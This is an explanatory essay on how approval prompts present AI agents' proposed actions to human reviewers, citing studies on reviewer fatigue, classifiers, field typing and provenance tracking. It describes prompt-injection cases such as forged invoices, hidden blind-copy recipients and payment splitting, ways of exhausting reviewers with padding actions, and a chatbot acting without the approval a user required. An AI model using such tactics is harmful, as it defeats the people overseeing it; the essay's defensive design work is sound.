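# Directing human reviewers to the consequential fields of an AI agent's proposed action

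## What does a person see when an AI agent asks permission to act?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by operating other software. It can send email, move money, edit files or run commands, so it can do damage before anyone reads its output. Many products therefore pause the agent before certain actions and ask a person to approve them. This person, the reviewer, may be the agent's user or someone whose job is to check the agent. The reviewer sees the proposed action on a screen or in a message called the approval card. A card can show a dozen or more values, and its designer has to get the reviewer to check the few that determine whether the action does harm.

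Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, checks the result and adjusts, repeating this until it finishes or needs a person. It has tools, an environment (the files, websites and systems it can reach) and a harness, which is the set of instructions and guardrails it operates under. The approval step is part of the harness. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program enforces the permission rules, and Anthropic notes that instructions to the model cannot change what the program allows. Ordinary program code can therefore also build the approval card, without relying on the model to describe its own action.

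### From the model's output to the click

Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a language model only emits a structured request, and the application's code (or, for a few tools, Anthropic's servers) runs the operation. This request, called a tool call, consists of the tool's name and a set of fields. Each field is a named argument with its value, such as amount = 18,400 in a request to pay an invoice.

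The application gives the model a schema in advance, which is a machine-readable description of the fields a tool takes. One common form comes from the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. Its *Tools* (2026) defines a tool by a name, a plain-language description and an input schema that lists the fields, their types and which are required. The standard's example is a weather tool with a single required text field, "location". Checking calls against a similar schema for payments would catch a missing account number or a word where the amount should be, but not a wrong account number in the correct format.

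*Tool Approvals*, a guide to the web-development company Vercel's toolkit for building AI applications, describes what happens after an agent proposes a tool call. The application passes the call to an approval rule that the developer wrote. The rule has four possible results: run the tool normally, run it and record an automatic approval, refuse it, or ask the user. To ask the user, the toolkit returns an approval request instead of running the tool, and the application displays a message on which the user clicks to approve or refuse. The application adds the answer to the conversation and calls the agent again. The toolkit then rechecks the input against the schema and reapplies the approval rule. If the user approved, the tool runs and its result goes back to the model. If the user refused, the model receives the refusal and may propose the same action again unless its instructions forbid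 it.

A developer can also give the server a secret key for signing each approval request. The signature ties the approval to the exact tool name, call identifier and input, so nobody can swap the account number between the click and the payment. However, the signature is equally valid whether the card displayed every field, a few of them or none, so it doesn't ensure that the reviewer sees the full input.

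### One payment, three displays

Suppose that a small company's agent proposes to pay a supplier's invoice of $18,400. The payee's name is right, but the account differs from the one the company paid last month. The supplier may have changed banks. Or the agent may have taken the number from a forged invoice. In either case someone ought to ring the supplier before the money leaves. The call has fourteen fields, and in JSON, the text format that tool calls commonly use, it looks like this:

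```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "input": {
    "api_version": "2026-09",
    "idempotency_key": "b7e1-40c2-9d3f",
    "locale": "en-US",
    "timeout_ms": 30000,
    "retry_policy": "exponential",
    "invoice_id": "HP-2291",
    "source_account": "operating-01",
    "payee_name": "Harlow Print",
    "payee_account": "8830172958",
    "amount": 18400.00,
    "currency": "USD",
    "pay_date": "2026-12-10",
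    "memo": "Autumn catalogue",
    "notify_list": ["billing@harlowprint.example"]
  }
}
```

This display has the advantage of leaving nothing out, but it gives the timeout the same prominence as the destination of the money. The payment service needs the first five fields to run the call, but they rarely affect whether a person should approve it. The idempotency key, for instance, lets the service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. The account number comes ninth. A reviewer who knows payments will probably skip to it, but the display doesn't help other reviewers find it.

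An application could instead show one sentence:

> Pay Harlow Print $18,400 for invoice HP-2291.

Anyone can read this request in a couple of seconds, and every word is true, but it omits the one field that is wrong. A conscientious reviewer who compares the name, amount and invoice number with the invoice will find that they all match, so the extra care will make the reviewer more confident in approving without revealing the error.

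A third option is a card built around the consequential fields, those whose wrong value would cause serious or irreversible harm:

```text
PAY AN INVOICE

Payee account    8830172958
Amount           18,400.00
Currency         USD
Notify           billing@harlowprint.example

Payee: Harlow Print        Invoice: HP-2291
From: operating-01         Pay date: 2026-12-10

Show 6 more fields

[ Approve ]   [ Reject ]
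```

The destination account determines who gets the money. Amount and currency belong together, since 18,400 yen is worth far less than 18,400 dollars. The notification list is easy to overlook, but a wrong address there sends the payment's details to a stranger, and nobody can unsend the email. The source account arguably belongs at the top too. With the card, a reviewer is less likely to find a problem in one of the six folded fields than with the JSON.

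None of the three displays shows that the account number has changed, because last month's number is not part of the call. The JSON and the card both contain the wrong number, but a reviewer who does not remember the old one would see nothing wrong with it. To expose the change, the application would have to look up the payment history and show the old account number beside the new one. By itself, the card only makes the reviewer more likely to think of checking the account number, because it puts the number where the reviewer is likely to look.

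### What current products show

No common standard determines which of these displays a reviewer sees. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to deny tool calls and that applications show a tool's inputs before sending them to a server, partly to prevent data leaks. The protocol leaves the form of the interface to the application's developers.

Developer frameworks also mostly leave developers to choose what the reviewer sees, and the samples in their documentation vary widely. Vercel's sample screen for a tool that runs shell commands shows Approve and Deny buttons and, if the developer has supplied one, a reason. A developer who copied it unchanged would be asking people to approve commands without seeing them. In TanStack's guide, *Tool Approval*, the developer writes the question as a template, and the sample produces "Send 20 to Ada?" That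 works well for a tool with two fields, but with fourteen it gives the one-sentence summary above, which omits the account unless the developer thinks to add it. The sample message in *Human-in-the-loop for tools*, from the workflow tool n8n, gives the tool's name and lists its parameters as JSON. The request can arrive through Slack, WhatsApp, email or half a dozen other channels, so a reviewer might well see the fourteen-field payment as a block of code on a phone.

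Finished products tend to combine a short description with the literal values. When Claude Code needs approval to run a command, its prompt shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and a note that the command requires approval. The user can accept, accept and stop being asked about similar commands, refuse, or sometimes hand approvals over to an automatic mode. Anthropic offers the "don't ask again" option only when the prompt can display everything the option would allow, which sensibly limits the permission to what the person has had a chance to read. A shell command is easy to show in full because it is essentially one field. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* handles arbitrary tools, and users must click a small arrow to see the full JSON input. OpenAI urges them to review that input carefully before any action that changes data.

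Some designers give each kind of action its own display. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a review layer that moves an agent's proposals from the text terminal to a browser, with separate views for emails, plans, code and a few other things. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives more general advice. It recommends a plain-language summary of the action, an expandable panel with the agent's reasons and prior steps, and three buttons: approve, reject and modify. A reviewer could have all of these for the payment to Harlow Print and still approve a payment to the wrong account.

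Platforms agree more on which buttons to give the reviewer than on what to show above them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, find that several large platforms have independently moved beyond a yes-or-no choice. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject each call, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person who changes the parameters. Editing helps only if the reviewer notices the wrong value. TanStack's version also replaces all the arguments at once, so a reviewer who corrects the account number also resubmits the other thirteen fields.

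Products also differ in what they ask a person to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Peiran Wang, Ying Li and Yuan Tian, 2026) compares products that ask about a whole plan, a set of file changes, a wider scope of access, or a single tool call. In some of the products that ask about each call, the approval applies to the tool in general rather than to the exact command. For the invoice, the reviewer would then see "may the agent use the payment tool?" rather than "may it send $18,400 to account 8830172958?", and only the second question gives the reviewer a reason to look at the fields.

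*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reports hands-on tests of five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's ordinary chat, ChatGPT's agent mode and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In late May and early June 2026, Michael and Roesner set up each agent in a clean environment and, where the product allowed it, connected a test Gmail account or a local folder. They then gave the agent tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks under each available permission setting.

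Four of the five systems asked the user for approval at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked about every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant approval in advance. Agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and accessed Gmail freely. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the user had chosen the "Needs approval" setting. The browser's log recorded that the call required no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. It is a mild case because the draft was not sent, but the user had chosen to be asked.

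Claude Cowork failed in a different way. When it asked for permission to delete files in a folder, its warning misstated how long the permission would last. An old session still had the permission when the user reopened it later, so a reviewer could read the whole request and still misunderstand what they were approving. The two researchers acknowledge that five closed products over a few weeks are a small sample and that the findings may soon be out of date, but the sample is enough to show that a setting's name is poor evidence of what the user will see.

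### Asking, showing and emphasising

These products differ on three decisions that people often treat as one: whether to ask a person for permission, what information to show when asking, and which parts of that information to emphasise.

Rules and thresholds determine whether an agent asks permission. Vercel's sample payment tool lets an administrator's payment through up to 1,000 and requests approval above that, so it would stop the $18,400 invoice for review but not a $900 payment to a thief. Claude Code checks its "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow". For agents that companies build inside ChatGPT, OpenAI lets each agent's builder decide when users get a request. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes separate Codex settings for when the agent must stop and whether the request goes to the user or to a second AI agent. Sending requests to a second agent is part of a wider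 move towards automated approval in 2026.

Most of the research concerns this first decision. Besides trying the five products, Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents. They sorted the systems by how users specify a policy, how software derives its internal rules from that policy and how it enforces them. Twelve of the 21 try to spare users the work of writing policies, twelve enforce their policies deterministically, and eleven base their policies on formal methods. None does all three. Only three rely on the user to judge actions as they come up, and none of the survey's categories concerns which fields the user sees when judging them.

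A developer can choose well when to ask for approval and still choose badly what to show or emphasise. For example, a developer could combine two of Vercel's samples, use the amount to decide that a payment needs a person's approval, and then present that person with two buttons and no amount. A message can also show a field without drawing attention to it. The n8n message shows every parameter without emphasising any. A card could show both the supplier's name and the account number, but print the name in large type at the top and the number in small grey type at the bottom. The discussion below covers what to show and what to emphasise once the software has stopped to ask a person.

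## How often do reviewers catch a harmful request when nothing points to it?

Hiding the boilerplate and putting the account number first is worthwhile only if reviewers miss harmful requests without these changes. The best measurement so far suggests that they miss most of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among the ordinary permission prompts of a coding session, and 13.6% refused it.

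### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic recruited the testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it ran nothing harmful. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused, so the unsafe approval rate (the share of harmful requests that reviewers approve) was 86.4%. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way.

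Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less as they answer more of them. But some of the decline could have another cause, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. People who approve without reading get through more prompts, so they may have been over-represented among the testers who reached the fiftieth. Fatigue within the session accounts for the smaller part of the failure, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

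Anthropic ran the same commands past auto mode, its automated substitute for the permission prompt. Auto mode allows plainly safe actions and sends the rest to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's commentary, so the agent cannot influence the decision with a persuasive justification. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. These figures imply that the classifier missed 116 commands and that 110 of those also got past the testers, so adding an inattentive person behind the classifier would have gained very little.

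The 13.6% figure may not match what happens in real work. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a deleted database, so they may have clicked faster than they would at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which ought to make people more careful. The command was also clearly dangerous and wasn't surrounded by a dozen other values. A wrong account number with the right number of digits would be harder to spot. Since most testers approved the command anyway, there is reason not to expect too much from layout alone.

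Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier, which is built to block clearly dangerous commands. The comparison also omits the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless requests that reviewers approve, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post includes the equivalent figure for the classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. Anthropic also reports there that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and concedes that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real, but in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the commands would still have got through and asks for more independent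 confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. The true rate for people doing their own work could well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher before anyone should rely on it for payments.

Data from real use point the same way, though less directly. Claude Code users refuse 3% of individual permission prompts and 39% of the agent's proposed plans. These figures don't measure how often users catch harmful requests, because most individual requests are harmless and people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as preferring another approach. Still, the gap suggests that people do object when they have a reason to read what they are asked to approve.

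In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, and found a similar division of effort. The developers reviewed plans in detail, rarely watched the agent carry them out, and afterwards tended to treat the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. A reviewer with that habit could miss a wrong account number for the Harlow Print invoice, because "Pay the supplier's invoice" would still be a good plan.

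Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own modes, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain part of the gap.

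On 14 August 2026 auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, and on 22 October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. If auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so the requests left for human review include some of the most important ones.

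### Habituation to repeated dialogs

Habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps repeating, partly explains the missed commands. People bring some of it with them. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that made the choice look voluntary lowered the rate of consent, although findings in social psychology had suggested the opposite. Users were more inclined to accept blindly when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement. They had apparently learned from other programs to click through such dialogs. The same habit may explain why so many of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command early in the session, before the session itself could have worn them down.

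The response also weakens quickly. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centres dropped sharply at the second exposure and fell further with later ones.

People see far more warnings in a laboratory session than in a normal day, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for longer. In their first experiment, 15 participants viewed warnings in a scanner on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. The average number of times a participant's gaze settled on a warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth.

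The second experiment measured what people did. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos, and tested them on the list beforehand. Among students whose warnings always looked the same, the share of risky apps refused fell from 87% to 55%. (It fell less among students whose warnings kept changing appearance.)

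These students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday, so a light load evidently doesn't prevent habituation. Rarity of danger doesn't explain the habituation either, because more than a third of the warnings contained a forbidden permission.

The students also started at a much higher level, 87%, compared with about 17% for Anthropic's testers early in a session. The two tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any single cause, but one difference is that the students had a short list of things to look for, while Anthropic's testers had to work out for themselves what would make a command dangerous.

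### Rare targets

Harmful requests are also rare, and people miss rare things more often even when they are looking for them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated it in a visual search task. When they cut the share of displays containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that searchers missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

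Do searchers lose the ability to tell a target from a harmless item, or do they become reluctant to report one? Signal detection theory separates the two. Applied to approvals, a hit is refusing a harmful request and a false alarm is refusing a harmless one:

```text
sensitivity   d' = z(hit rate) - z(false-alarm rate)
criterion     c  = -1/2 × [ z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate) ]
```

The function z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well a person distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, and the criterion measures how much evidence the person demands before refusing. Suppose a reviewer catches 93% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses about 6% of harmless ones. The reviewer then starts demanding more evidence, with sensitivity unchanged. The catch rate can drop to 70% while wrongful refusals drop below 1%, which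 would look like an improvement to a colleague waiting for approvals.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion shifted strongly towards answering "absent" (1.80 on a standardised scale), with no reliable change in sensitivity (0.13). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average. The shift was also larger in experiments that told searchers after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers plausibly learn to expect nothing harmful in the same way, when nothing goes wrong after they approve a request, although none of these experiments involved approving an agent's actions.

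People also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects per display as targets became rarer. If reviewers read tool calls in the same way, the later fields get the least attention, including the account number in the JSON version of the invoice payment.

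### Planting test items

If reviewers miss harmful requests because these requests are rare, planting some could make them more common. Many countries already require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious guns and explosives into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. It is used mainly for training and monitoring, and screeners whose monthly scores fall too low must take remedial training. An application could plant dangerous approval requests just as safely by changing only the displayed text, as Anthropic's experimenters did 1,053 times.

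Planted items may restore vigilance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of displays. When the researchers added 50 test displays that each contained a T, and gave feedback after each one, students found a larger share of the Ts in the 250 ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. In a later version with eye tracking, detection rose from 68% to 75.6%. Students scanned about as many items as before when no target was present, but their eyes went first to items resembling the planted targets. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

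But the benefit was limited to the targets used in the tests. In one experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os, and when every test display contained the same letter, they got better at detecting only that letter. By analogy, planting wrong account numbers might get reviewers to check account numbers without making them any better at noticing a stranger's address in the notification list. Whoever plants the tests therefore has to know in advance which fields can cause harm.

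Other results are less encouraging. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including pairing searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. Two readers are a demanding comparison, so test cases may still be useful, but the result suggests that an organisation approving large payments might do better to add a second reviewer. Planted items also add to the number of requests. They made up one display in six in Becker and colleagues' first experiment, which would be a lot of extra work for someone already clicking through a hundred prompts.

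### Attention as a budget

Each unnecessary request uses up attention that a later, dangerous request may need. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a simulation. A risk score decides whether each of an agent's actions runs automatically or goes to a person, whose reliability depends on how many requests have already arrived:

```text
reliability = max( 0.2,  1 - 0.02 × max(0, requests so far - capacity) )
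```

With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20% at the sixty-fifth, where it stays. Sending this reviewer more actions means that fewer dangerous ones run without review, but the reviewer tires and approves more of them by mistake. Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions, most of them deliberately difficult. The best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through.

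An attacker could exploit the same decline by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the software refers 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions produce 44 requests, which is 19 more than the reviewer's capacity. Reliability drops by 38 points, and the attack succeeds about 40% of the time. If the software refers only 26% of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless ones before the reviewer begins to tire.

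Turan acknowledges that the conclusion follows from the assumed decline and not from observing people. Anthropic's experiment supports the direction of the decline but not the starting point, because the simulated reviewer begins at 100% and the real testers began at about 17%. Budgeting attention matters less when reviewers have little of it to begin with. If testers had been as alert at their fiftieth prompt as they were near the start, the unsafe approval rate at that point would have been about 83% instead of about 95%.

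Deciding what deserves the reviewer's attention is also difficult. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers, each of whom sorted the 125 actions into safe, needing approval, and blocked. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. This is usually described as moderate. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Because the reviewers were AI personas, the result doesn't measure how far human reviewers agree. The difficulty also applies to some actions more than others. People can reasonably differ on whether an agent should install a software package without asking, but whether account 8830172958 belongs to Harlow Print is a matter of fact that a telephone call will settle.

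### Choosing when to ask

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) work out where in a long task an agent should stop for confirmation. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents and saw a recurring sequence. A person checks the result, looks back through the steps for the first error, tells the agent how to correct it, and waits while the agent redoes everything from there. Searching and redoing take a long time if the person checks only at the end, but checking after every step is so slow that one participant said they might as well do the job themselves.

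Their model weighs these costs. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the agent considers running on to step j before the next check. The expected time to finish is:

```text
  time to check at step j
+ P(steps i+1 to j are all correct) × best expected time from j onwards
+ sum over each step m from i+1 to j:
    P(the first error is at m) × ( time to inspect steps i+1 to m
                                 + time to explain the correction
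                                 + time to redo steps m to j
                                 + best expected time from m-1 onwards )
```

An algorithm starts at the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each position. In an example with five steps, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two right and an 85 to 90% chance on each of the others. Once the user has verified step 1, the best schedule is to check after steps 2, 3 and 5, so the checks are closer together where the agent is more likely to fail.

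Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The schedule cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. Nearly all the time saved was on tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. When errors came late, the extra checks slowed people slightly. Each check took 38% less time on average because people had fewer steps to consider.

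The study shows that well-placed interruptions can save time compared with a single late one, but its model measures only time, so it doesn't show that they prevent harm. The model fixes a mistake by redoing the step, which wouldn't recover a payment that has reached a thief. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. The model also assumes that a user who checks a step judges it correctly, and it then treats all earlier steps as correct. Reviewers like Anthropic's testers would often approve the error, which would direct later searches away from it.

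Asking reviewers less often can still help, especially if software removes the harmless requests and keeps the suspicious ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier flags 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, the rates Anthropic reports from two different tests. Out of 10,000 actions, it would flag about nine of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones. Nearly one in five of the actions a person reviewed would then be dangerous, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect as well as reduce fatigue. Skipping requests at random would also reduce the reviewer's workload, but dangerous actions would be just as rare among the requests that remained. The classifier would still miss about one of the ten dangerous actions, which would run without review.

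Reviewers who see fewer requests also get less practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue from earlier research on automation that people who hand over a task gradually lose the skill and awareness they need to supervise it. If that also holds for approvals, someone who reviews only two payments a month may avoid fatigue but forget what a normal payment looks like.

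And however rarely the request comes, even a rested reviewer can't check an account number that the request leaves out.

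## Which fields of an action matter, and how can software tell?

Before an application can direct a reviewer to the account number, it must pick that field out from the other thirteen in the Harlow Print payment. A field can deserve attention because its value is likely to be wrong, or because a wrong value would do serious harm. The fields most likely to be wrong are often not the ones where an error would do the most harm. An agent probably garbles memos more often than account numbers, since it composes the memo and copies the number, but a bookkeeper can sort out a garbled memo in a few minutes, while a wrong account number can cost $18,400. Software can gather evidence about the likelihood of an error or the harm it would do in at least six ways, each with a blind spot that this payment exposes.

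### Declared types and effect classes

In the simplest method, the tool's developer declares what each field represents. The payment tool's schema already assigns data types, but these don't distinguish the account number from the memo or the idempotency key, because all three are text. The application needs a second set of types, such as amount, recipient, account, path and URL.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) presents an approval gateway, ASU, that uses such types. ASU assigns each action to one of eight effect classes (read, write, delete, send, pay, exec, net or admin) and treats every recipient, account, URL and path as a target. The card's title lists all the targets. For Harlow Print, the class would be "pay", and the title would include the payee's account and the notification address but not the locale or timeout. Listing every target defeats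 a simple trick in which a compromised agent emails a report to the user's boss and blind-copies the attacker, which a reviewer would miss if the card showed only the "to" field.

Showing a reviewer only the payee and the amount can hide the harmful part of an action. Kodathala and colleagues compared this short card with a full one on attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. A simulated reviewer let through 20% of the attacks with the short card and 6% with the full one, because the harm was sometimes in an email's subject, body or extra recipient. The researchers had to assume how often the reviewer would overlook each kind of difference, so the exact percentages mean little, but no reviewer can catch a bad recipient that the card leaves out.

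Other researchers classify fields by their role in the call. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, PACT, that uses six roles: target, command, credential, content, selector (which picks out an object) and control (which changes a tool's behaviour). *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) defines a field as "authority-bearing" if changing its value can change whom or what the call reaches, or the authority it runs with. Both schemes aim to stop attackers from redirecting calls, and neither has an obvious place for an amount. If an agent proposed paying $184,000 to the right supplier, software that used only these schemes would emphasise the account number and overlook the amount.

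Often nobody has declared the fields' roles, so software has to guess them. Fan and colleagues' software drafts the roles from the names, data types and descriptions in the schema, so that "recipient" becomes a target and a message body becomes content. It got 87.1% of roles right on 20 real tools. Ameur and colleagues' software inferred roles for 150 fields from six third-party connectors and missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing ones. On an approval card, such a miss would hide a destination among minor settings such as timeouts. Field names are also unreliable, since "query" may be harmless search text in one tool and a database command in another.

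The Model Context Protocol has a standard place for a developer's declarations, but they describe whole tools. A post on these annotations by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains the four yes-or-no hints:

| Hint | What it describes | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | the tool changes nothing | no |
| destructiveHint | its changes can destroy something, instead of only adding | yes |
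| idempotentHint | repeating the same call is safe | no |
| openWorldHint | the tool deals with outside systems or people | yes |

With these hints, a developer can record that the payment tool changes something and reaches outside the company, but can't mark the account number. "Destructive" also describes payments poorly. A payment adds a line to a ledger and deletes nothing, so an honest developer might say that the tool is not destructive. A developer could instead put field types in the tool's free-form metadata. This would work where one company runs both the server and the application, but other applications would ignore the extra entries.

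The hints also come from the server's developer, whom the application may have no reason to trust. A developer can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Few applications also use the hints at all. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source applications and development kits, and in 39 of them a destructive hint did not affect whether the user was asked to confirm. They estimate that 70% of destructive tools in the protocol's official registry have neither a confirmation step nor a destructive hint, although the uncertainty is wide (43 to 88%).

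In the sample, 60.7% of the combinations of a destructive tool and an application run without any enforced approval. If applications followed the cautious defaults and asked about every tool that nobody had annotated as safe, this would fall to 5.4%. But the share of harmless tools that trigger a request would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, so reviewers would face many more requests with no problem to find.

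### Rules on values

A declared type marks the account number on every payment, including the hundredth payment to the same account. Rules based on a field's value are more selective. ASU asks for approval when an amount exceeds a threshold or a target is new, and Vercel's sample rule similarly applies to payments above 1,000. Developers write these rules to decide whether to ask a person, but an application can also show the result on the card. For example, it can print "First payment to this account" beside the number to give the reviewer a reason to doubt it.

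A first-time rule would flag the Harlow Print payment if it checked whether the company had paid this account before, but not if it checked only the payee's name, because the name belongs to a long-standing supplier. ASU applies its check to each target separately, so a stranger's address in the notification list would also trigger it.

A large payment can avoid a threshold if it is split into smaller ones. Twenty payments of $920 add up to $18,400, but none exceeds $1,000. ASU's default policy therefore requires approval again after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, so the software must track what it has already allowed. Kodathala and colleagues found that Google's Agent Payments Protocol enforces a running budget only if the developer stores past spending and adds it up. Otherwise, two payments that each fit the budget will both pass, even if their total exceeds it.

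First-time rules fire for every new supplier and every genuine change of bank, so most of their warnings will be false. If an attacker gets one small payment approved, the account is no longer new, so the rule won't fire for the large payment that follows.

### Where a value came from

Provenance is the record of where a value came from. An account number that the user typed deserves more trust than one that the agent read in a stranger's email. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, apply this idea to agents. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that both keep untrusted data away from the model that plans the agent's actions by using security labels that follow the data through the system. Costa, Köpf and colleagues designed FIDES so that a policy can treat the fields of one call differently (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). For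 example, a policy can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing its text to come from a web search.

The labels have to survive copying. In PACT, when the agent combines two values, the result keeps both sets of origins and the lower level of trust:

```text
origins(a and b) = origins(a) ∪ origins(b)
trust(a and b)   = min( trust(a), trust(b) )
```

PACT tracks a value's source from step to step, so an account number that the agent copies from a PDF into a note, and from the note into a payment, still counts as coming from the PDF. When Fan and colleagues turned off tracking between steps, the share of test attacks that PACT stopped fell from 100% to 80%. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) treats a value's passing through two or more untrusted retrievals as in itself a sign that someone is disguising its source.

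Suppose the user wrote "pay Harlow Print's invoice HP-2291". The payee's name and the invoice number come from the user, and the source account and timeout come from the company's settings. The agent read the account number, the amount and the memo text in a PDF attached to an email. Software that combines roles with provenance would flag the account number, because an untrusted document determines where the money goes. It would not flag the memo, although the memo came from the same PDF.

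But genuine invoices arrive by email too, so the software would flag the account number on every invoice, and the flag would look the same whether the invoice was forged or real. *ToolFence* (2026) applies a narrower test to a similar payment: whether the recipient came from the bill the user named or from some other message. This catches an attacker who sends new bank details in a separate email, but not one whose forged invoice is the bill the user named.

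Software can also misidentify where a value came from. On the 20 real tools, Fan and colleagues' software identified the origin of 77.4% of values correctly. Searching the text the agent read for a matching string is unreliable, because a number may appear in several places and an amount the agent calculated may not appear at all. *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) describes a more careful method, which reconstructs the facts the agent needed to produce a value and links each one to the passage that supports it.

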